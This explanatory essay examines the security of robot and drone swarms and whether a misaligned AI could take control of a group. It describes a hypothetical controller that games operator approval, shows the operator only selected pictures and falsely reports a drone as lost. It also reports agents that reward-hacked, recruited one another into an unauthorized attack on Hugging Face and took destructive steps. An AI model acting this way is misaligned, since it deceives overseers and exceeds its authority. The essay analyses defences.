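Published accounts differ on how far a report could be from the swarm's estimate before the program rejected it. Strobel and colleagues give the limit as 20 percentage points, but a later paper that all three co-wrote gives it as 10. The smaller number fits the results better. With nine robots falsely reporting 0%, the first estimate would be about 15.6%. A limit of 20 points would accept both those reports and the honest reports of 25%, leaving the error near 9.4 points. A limit of 10 points would exclude the false reports and keep most of the honest ones.

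In simulation, the scheme did about as well when the lying robots reported random values, and when Strobel and colleagues increased the swarm to 120 robots with a quarter of them lying. But it treated some honest robots unfairly. In one long simulation with 24 robots, two honest ones earned far fewer tokens than the others because they had submitted inaccurate estimates early on, after seeing few tiles.

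Wise and colleagues criticized an earlier shared-ledger scheme for slow agreement and for messages 40 times larger than those of a simple vote. The 2023 version used a lighter method of agreeing on new blocks, and the robots' small computers ran it easily. But an attacker who controls more than half of the robots could still decide what the ledger contains.

Strobel and colleagues also foresaw that a cleverer liar could stay just within the limit and slowly push the estimate in one direction. They expected this to do limited harm, and proposed that robots commit to an encoded estimate before seeing any others. They tested neither the attack nor the remedy.

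### Liars who stay within the limit

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack. Its "smart" liars always reported 9 percentage points less than the swarm's current estimate, with a little random noise so that their reports were not identical. These reports fell within the filter's 10-point limit, so the filter accepted them and the estimate moved towards zero.

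The damage depends on how many liars there are. Suppose 15 honest robots always report 25% and nine smart liars always report 9 percentage points below the current estimate. The estimate then settles at 19.6%, which is 5.4 points too low. Nine crude liars do more harm to a plain average, but the smart liars never run out of tokens, because the program accepts and rewards their reports.

With 12 honest robots and 12 smart liars, the estimate would settle at 16%. An honest report of 25% would then be only 1 percentage point inside the filter's limit. Real readings vary by more than that, so the filter would start to reject honest robots, and each rejection would lower the estimate further.

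Zakir and colleagues also simulated a swarm of eight robots, half of them compromised from the start, and then added only honest robots, but the swarm did not recover. Once the compromised robots have pulled the estimate below 15%, the filter rejects an accurate report of 25% because it is more than 10 percentage points away. New robots that report accurately lose their tokens to the compromised ones.

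If a limit is fixed and public, lying robots can stay just within it. Zakir and colleagues therefore let the robots vote on which members to expel, and each robot uses a private method to decide which others to suspect. About every eight minutes, the robots check one another's recent estimates. If at least half of the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, call for a vote, each eligible robot submits a list of suspects. The program then expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it.

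In the experiments, all the honest robots suspected any group of three or more robots with nearly identical estimates. If they found none, they looked for unusually distant estimates. The liars voted against robots whose estimates were close to the average. Newcomers had to submit either one or ten estimates before they could vote.

Zakir and colleagues ran each setting ten times, starting each hour-long simulation with 12 robots. The white tiles were clustered, so honest robots' estimates varied more and were harder to tell from false ones.

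In the first experiment, four of the 12 robots were liars at the start. Three newcomers replaced each expelled robot, each with a 50% chance of being a liar. Against smart liars, the vote kept the error within about 5 percentage points, but liars still made up around a third of the swarm. With the shorter wait, the robots expelled fewer of the liars and more of the honest robots.

In the second, harsher experiment, all 12 original robots were honest, but every newcomer was a liar, and two more joined for each robot expelled. With the ten-estimate wait, liars reached as much as 80% of the swarm, but they could not yet vote. No new liars joined during the last 15 minutes, and the honest robots brought the liars' share below a third. With the one-estimate wait, newcomers could vote almost at once. They expelled the original honest robots and reached up to 100% of the swarm. Only the original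 robots could add blocks to the ledger, so expelling them could also halt the ledger and prevent further votes.

The third experiment mixed honest and compromised newcomers. With the longer wait, the swarm almost doubled in size by the end and expelled nearly all the smart liars, but it also expelled many honest robots. Some honest robots were expelled because the rule for detecting collusion treats close agreement as suspicious, and honest robots' estimates get closer together as they see more of the floor.

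Zakir and colleagues repeated the second experiment with real robots, but only once for each combination of liar and waiting time. The numbers of robots changed in much the same way as in simulation, which supports the simulator, but one run per combination is too few to show how often the vote fails.

### From floor tiles to armed drones

These experiments show that a swarm isn't secure just because it has no central controller, but that a decentralized group can sometimes limit the influence of its compromised members. However, errors are easier to correct when estimating the colour of a floor than when choosing a target to strike. The floor doesn't move, every robot can examine it many times, and the swarm can correct a bad estimate in the next round. A vehicle may be visible to only one drone for a few seconds, and nobody can reverse a strike.

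Fast drones also have much less time. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 300 m in the 15 seconds between blocks. It could fly nearly 10 km, more than the length of the search area, in the eight minutes between Zakir and colleagues' checks. Strobel and colleagues suggest that a swarm could use its ledger for safety-critical data and let each robot handle time-critical data itself. The search drones might record on the ledger which drones belong to the group and how many have confirmed a sighting, but each avoid collisions on its own.

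Jamming or hills can also cut off a small group of drones in which the compromised ones are the majority. Suppose an attacker controls five of the 24 drones. If six drones lose contact with the rest and four of them are compromised, the attacker controls that group. The majority rule for split groups would stop the group from authorizing a strike, though it would also stop an honest group of six.

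A drone expelled from the swarm's ledger is still flying among the others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Flocking control against the malicious agent*, point out that a compromised drone can change how strongly it is attracted to or repelled by its neighbours, and so crash into them, split the flock or escape. They argue that merely excluding such a drone is not a suitable defence for aircraft that have to fly around one another. They propose instead that its neighbours surround it at equal distances, so that the attractions and repulsions acting on it cancel out. This works only if the drone still follows a distorted version of the flocking rule, because an attacker flying it by remote control could steer it into one of the drones around it.

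A hijacked armed drone can also do serious harm by firing its own weapon, without influencing the others. The experiments did not test this, because they measured whether swarm members that sent false information could corrupt a shared estimate. A separate cut-off on the weapon would address the danger more directly than any vote among the drones. It would also limit the harm an attacker could do by steering the uncompromised drones, as long as each needed the operator's permission to strike and could not get it from its neighbours.

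How well the defences work also depends on how the attacker gets in. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of the 24 drones, the chance of capturing at least 13 would be less than one in ten million. But if all 24 ran the same software and a single flaw opened them all, the attacker would have a 10% chance of capturing the whole swarm, leaving no honest majority to vote.

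## Can one misaligned AI take control of the whole group?

The people who deployed the mission controller have already given it authority over the drones, so if it is misaligned, it doesn't have to break in, whereas an outsider who wants to exploit a flaw shared by all 24 drones still has to find the flaw and get in.

### A controller that already has the authority

Suppose the mission controller in the search is a learned program that was rewarded in training whenever the drones found a vehicle that the operator accepted as the right one. Its designers wanted it to find the right vehicle, but it may have learned to pursue the operator's acceptance instead. Finding the right vehicle usually achieves both goals. If that vehicle has left the rectangle, though, the controller might pick a similar one that the operator is likely to accept.

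The controller could then order drone 11 to follow the similar vehicle. The order would carry a valid signature, so drone 11 would obey it. The controller could send the operator only the two or three pictures in which the vehicle looks most like the right one. If the operator became suspicious and called the drones back, the recall might also pass through the controller, which could report that drone 11 had lost contact.

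Defences against outsiders don't help much here. A signature proves who sent an order but not whether the order serves the mission. The separate plan checker and the cut-off on each drone would still work, but only against orders that break a written limit. The operator has the best chance of noticing the deception if some information reaches them without passing through the controller.

No public record describes a drone controller behaving this way. In the example, the AI only needs to have learned a goal slightly different from the intended one and to control what its supervisor sees, even if it doesn't want power.

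### When nobody is left to refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power because, once software replaces soldiers and officials, the group no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse. The same reasoning applies when the AI itself is trying to seize power.

Having many separate pilots can protect against unlawful orders. If 24 pilots each had an independent 5% chance of refusing such an order, the chance that at least one would refuse would be about 71%, compared with 5% if a single program with the same chance of refusing flew all 24 aircraft.

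The figure of 71% is too high because soldiers don't decide independently. They train to obey and they watch one another, and many coups have succeeded with human armies. One refusal also might not stop the other 23 pilots. But refusal can spread just as obedience can, and a plotter can't be sure in advance which will happen, an uncertainty that is much smaller with software.

Engineers could also build an AI that refuses unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript would. This would protect against a human plotter who couldn't retrain the AI. It wouldn't protect against a misaligned controller that issues the unlawful orders itself, unless the drones or a separate program could refuse them.

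A more practical objection is that drones depend on people to charge, arm, repair and launch them. A controller that turned on its operator would have 24 drones for one flight, because the ground crew would then stop helping. This dependence is a strong reason to doubt that a small fleet could take over anything larger than the area it is flying over. It offers less protection during the flight, because the crew would have launched what looked like an ordinary mission. The protection will also weaken as machines take over the ground crew's work.

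One participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting a coup with AI would make it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the job and couldn't easily use people to control it, presumably because anyone they brought in might expose them. The participant accepted that a successful human coup would be evidence that the AI was obedient, which is why some people see human misuse and AI takeover as opposite risks.

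### What a decentralized swarm still shares

An emergent swarm has no mission controller to become misaligned, but it can still have a *common dependency*, which is something all the drones rely on, so its failure affects them all at once. A single AI could gain control of the group through any of three such dependencies.

The drones may all carry the same trained model. If that model learned to behave badly in some situation, all the drones in that situation could behave badly at once, without sending each other messages or agreeing on a plan.

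The drones may also take updates from one channel. An AI with permission to write and approve updates would have more power than a mission controller, because it could change the target description, the lost-link rule and the software that checks for a stop order. A mission controller can normally only give orders that this software accepts.

Finally, the drones may rely on one issuer for the keys that prove their identities, as in the blocklist scheme of Wardega and colleagues. An AI that held copies of all 24 keys could send messages in any drone's name. Wardega and colleagues count any robot whose secret key has been stolen as hostile, so by their definition the swarm would have no honest members left. They consider a central issuer reasonable for a swarm whose membership never changes, but a group that replaces crashed drones during a campaign would have to keep using the issuer, which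 gives an AI more chances to interfere with it.

As the break-in example showed, a common dependency greatly changes the odds. With an independent 10% chance for each drone, the exact probability of losing at least 13 of the 24 is

P = Σ C(24, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(24−k), for k = 13 to 24

Here C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k drones from 24. The total probability is about 9 in 100 million. A shared fault with the same 10% chance of occurring is more than a million times as likely to affect a majority of the drones.

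Real swarms would have both independent and shared faults. Suppose each drone has a 9% chance of being compromised on its own, and there is also a 1% chance of a shared fault that compromises them all. The chance of losing the majority is then about 1%, almost all of it from the shared fault. Halving the 9% would barely change this total, while halving the 1% would nearly halve it.

### Rules without goals

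In an emergent swarm, however, a drone that adds up separation, alignment and cohesion has no goals of its own, so it can't have misaligned ones. It doesn't model its operator, and it can't deliberately behave well in tests and differently later. If all 24 drones run this formula, they might share a bug, but sharing the formula is no reason to fear that they will turn against anyone.

This moves the risk to whoever sets the rules. The Hungarian team tuned its flock with a simple optimizer, but engineers could give the same job to an AI agent that writes the code and chooses the weights. A misaligned agent could then take control of the swarm before launch, and the drones would follow its rules. People have a better chance of catching this than a deception in flight, because they can read short rules and test them for weeks. The Pentagon's requirement that a person approve AI-written changes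 to critical software is useful for the same reason, as long as the reviewer understands how a change would affect the whole group.

Learned programs lose much of this advantage, and drones are starting to use them. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys drones that follow instructions in ordinary language. Early systems had separate programs for mapping, path planning and flight control, which made them easy to interpret but poor at adapting. Newer ones use large models that combine perception, reasoning and control, and some go directly from camera images to flight commands. Several of the surveyed systems control groups of drones. In Swarm-GPT, a language model plans and a separate filter checks the plan for safety. SwarmVLM uses a model that interprets images and text to tune control parameters during flight.

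At Bordeaux, one alignment setting was enough to line up a whole flock. A language model that can change such settings on every drone may effectively direct the group without giving orders, even though the drones still follow local rules.

Chen and colleagues also list limited onboard computing power as a main obstacle to using large models. Engineers who can't fit a large model on each drone may run one on the ground, which brings back a central controller, or put the same small model on every drone. Either way, all the drones depend on the same model. Several of the researchers work for Autel Robotics, a drone maker, so they have an interest in this technology succeeding, though they describe its problems at length.

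### 1,200 software agents and a message board

The best evidence on whether many copies of a learned model would act together comes from software agents, not drones. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe what happened. METR evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

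OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking ability and meant each to work alone. But their isolation depended on a shared service for installing software, which its makers had not designed to keep users apart. Some agents discovered that they could use it to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which no human directed.

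The group began without a leader but soon developed coordinators. One agent issued about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July. Its share had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were active. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator, often through other agents. Some agents persuaded others to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. The agents also adopted signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, though these did not always work.

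A goal could pass from one agent to another in a message. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted it was allowed to attack an outside company's systems. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. The equivalent in a swarm would be an armed drone that accepted a neighbour's message as the operator's permission to strike. A conventional program that required the operator's signature would prevent this particular mistake.

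METR found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and that over 90% of them joined it. That figure doesn't apply to agents in general, because all 533 were already taking part in something unauthorized. They also had similar reasons to take part. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were stuck on very hard or impossible tasks and were trying to trick the scoring program. This is reward hacking, which means getting a higher score in a way the designers did not intend. The controller that pursued its operator's acceptance had the same kind of flaw.

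Most of the activity came from a single model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part. Some agents refused to join, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data. Agents that share a model can therefore make different choices, depending on what they have read and done before. The refusals slowed some actions but did not stop the attack. Activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once.

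METR sorted through most of the records with AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so many of its counts are estimates. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, although METR says it disclosed any redaction important to its conclusions. Nobody ran the agents involved in the incident under a central controller to see whether they would have behaved better.

The incident weakens the claim that a group without a central controller is safe from a shared misaligned goal. Nobody put one agent in charge, but hundreds of agents adopted a goal that their developers had not given them. This applies to drones only if they run programs that can form plans and persuade each other. A drone that can broadcast only its position and velocity couldn't recruit another drone to a new goal.

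### Teams with one faulty member

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared teams of language-model agents under controlled conditions. The researchers took six existing systems with two to five agents each and made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle errors or by inserting errors directly into its messages. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and worked on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

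Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where one agent oversaw others that talked among themselves. It fell by 10.5% in flat teams, whose members exchanged messages as equals, and by 23.7% in linear teams, which passed work along a chain. Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical teams did best because the agent at the top saw several versions of each answer and could reject a bad one.

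These results don't measure what happens when the leader is faulty, so their apparent support for a mission controller applies only when the controller itself is sound. In the hierarchical teams, the faulty agent was always a debater or a problem solver, never the judge or critic that produced the final result. The ranking is also weak evidence about large groups, because the six systems differed in more than their structure and one of the two flat systems had only two agents.

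Extra checking helped more than the choice of structure. Huang and colleagues let every agent challenge the messages it received and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, the two measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two weaker systems where the team tried both.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled the comparison more carefully. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving each structure the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Teams whose members worked without communicating amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. Teams with a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4, because the coordinator checked the members' work before combining it.

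This is not a comparison between central and decentralized control, because the drones in an emergent swarm do communicate, and Kim and colleagues treated teams whose members talk directly to one another as a separate category. The agents also made their errors in the ordinary course of their work, so the figure of 4.4 describes an honest coordinator that catches unintentional mistakes.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for the difference. Suppose n agents each make an error with probability p, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. If a coordinator catches a fraction d of the errors, the chance of failure is

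1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

With 24 agents, each with a 1% chance of error, the result fails 21% of the time without a coordinator (d = 0) and 5.8% of the time with one that catches three-quarters of the errors. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the coordinator catches them at a steady rate. Neither assumption is safe if the agents and the coordinator all run the same model, because the agents may tend to make the same mistakes and the coordinator may tend to overlook them. A misaligned coordinator could also let through any error that suited it and add others.

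*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a newer experiment on faulty messages between agents, reversed Huang's ranking. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, while hierarchical teams completed 3.2% and teams working in sequence 3.3%. The hierarchical teams had only one route for information, but the flat teams had a second, so later agents could still get what they needed when a message on the first route went wrong.

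The advantage of a second route depended on where the fault occurred. The second route helps if it already holds a correct copy of the information. If the fault occurs before the information reaches either route, both carry the same bad information, which is another shared dependency.

The flat teams' failures were also harder to notice. In a matched set of runs, flat teams failed 32.1% of the time, and 51.6% of those failures were silent (nothing flagged them). Hierarchical teams failed 94.7% of the time, but only 18.1% of those failures were silent. Both designs therefore failed silently in about 17% of runs, and the flat teams did better only because they had fewer failures that were flagged. Since a misaligned AI would try to cause silent failures, the overall success rate overstates how much protection a flat team would give against one.

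None of these experiments included a misaligned team leader, and none used robots. The results are better evidence for independent checks and separate sources of information than for either central or decentralized control.

### Different models on different drones

If a shared model is the danger, engineers could load different models onto different drones. The table shows the effect, assuming each model independently has a 10% chance of being misaligned and engineers divide the 24 drones equally among the models.

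| Number of models | Drones with each model | Chance that at least 13 drones are misaligned | Chance that some drones are misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 12 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8% | 27% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.37% | 34% |
| 24 | 1 | 0.000009% | 92% |

Running different models on the drones makes a misaligned majority much less likely, but makes it more likely that the group will contain some misaligned drones. This is a good trade if the drones vote on everything important and a misaligned minority can do little by itself, but it may be a bad one if each drone can fire a weapon without the others. If the group is split evenly between only two models, a misaligned half could also block any decision that needs a majority.

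The figures also depend on the models failing independently. Using different models doesn't guarantee this, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. At Hugging Face, agents running two different OpenAI models took part in the same attack. Models from separate companies would probably differ more, but nobody has measured how much more in drones.

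Using different models across the swarm also has drawbacks. Engineers have to test every model alone and in combination with the others. Many of the mathematical guarantees for swarms depend on the robots being identical, so they would no longer apply. Each supplier may bring its own update channel, which gives attackers another way in. And if one model is clearly the best, every drone that carries a different one will perform worse.

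### Splitting authority

Engineers could also divide the important decisions among several programs. One might plan the search, a second approve each plan, and a third hold the keys for changing the drones' software. If the planner and the approver each have an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that both are is 1%. But the chance that at least one is misaligned is 19%, and either could stop the mission by refusing to cooperate. If there are three approvers and any two can approve a plan, it takes two misaligned approvers to pass a bad plan or block a good one. The chance that at least two are misaligned is 2.8%.

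As with the drones, these figures assume that misalignment in the planner is independent of misalignment in the approver. If the two are copies of one model, the chance that both are misaligned could be close to 10%. A short conventional program is a better approver for anything engineers can express as a fixed limit.

Another option is to divide the fleet. Two controllers with separate keys could direct 12 drones each, so that one misaligned controller would gain only half the group. The controllers would have to hand over any drone that crossed between their halves of the rectangle, and neither could borrow the other's nearest drone without asking. Dividing the planning among several agents may reduce performance even more. On tasks that required planning in sequence, every kind of team that Kim and colleagues tested did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. Their tasks were not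 drone missions, but the result is a reason to split the approval of plans before splitting the planning.

Splitting authority over updates interferes less with the mission, because nobody needs an update in flight. Each update could require signatures from two organizations, and engineers could install it on six drones and fly them for a week before updating the rest. During that week, the other 18 would still have any security flaw the update was meant to fix. Testing on six drones also wouldn't expose a model that behaved well until the whole fleet carried it. The same two organizations could each hold half of the authority to issue keys, but then the group couldn't add a replacement drone when either was out of contact.

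### Asking a person before using force

Requiring independent approval for force restores a person who can refuse. But if that operator sees only pictures chosen by the mission controller, a misaligned controller can obtain approval for the wrong target. The drone's camera could instead digitally sign its pictures before any learned program handles them and send them to the operator over a separate link. The operator's permission, valid for one target, would then go directly to the cut-off on the weapon's release.

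Waiting for the operator's approval slows the swarm down. If each decision takes 20 seconds and all 24 drones ask at once, the last one waits eight minutes. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers 8 km in that time, which is longer than the search area. The operator would also be under pressure to approve requests without studying the pictures, particularly after a long series of correct ones. And a drone that can't fire can still follow and film people it wasn't authorized to watch.

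Approval by one person also does not solve the problem that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar began with. If a single commander can release every weapon in the fleet, a misaligned AI can't use force on its own, but a human plotter needs only that commander's agreement. Armed forces could require approval from two people in different chains of command, but approval would take longer and there would be a second link to protect.
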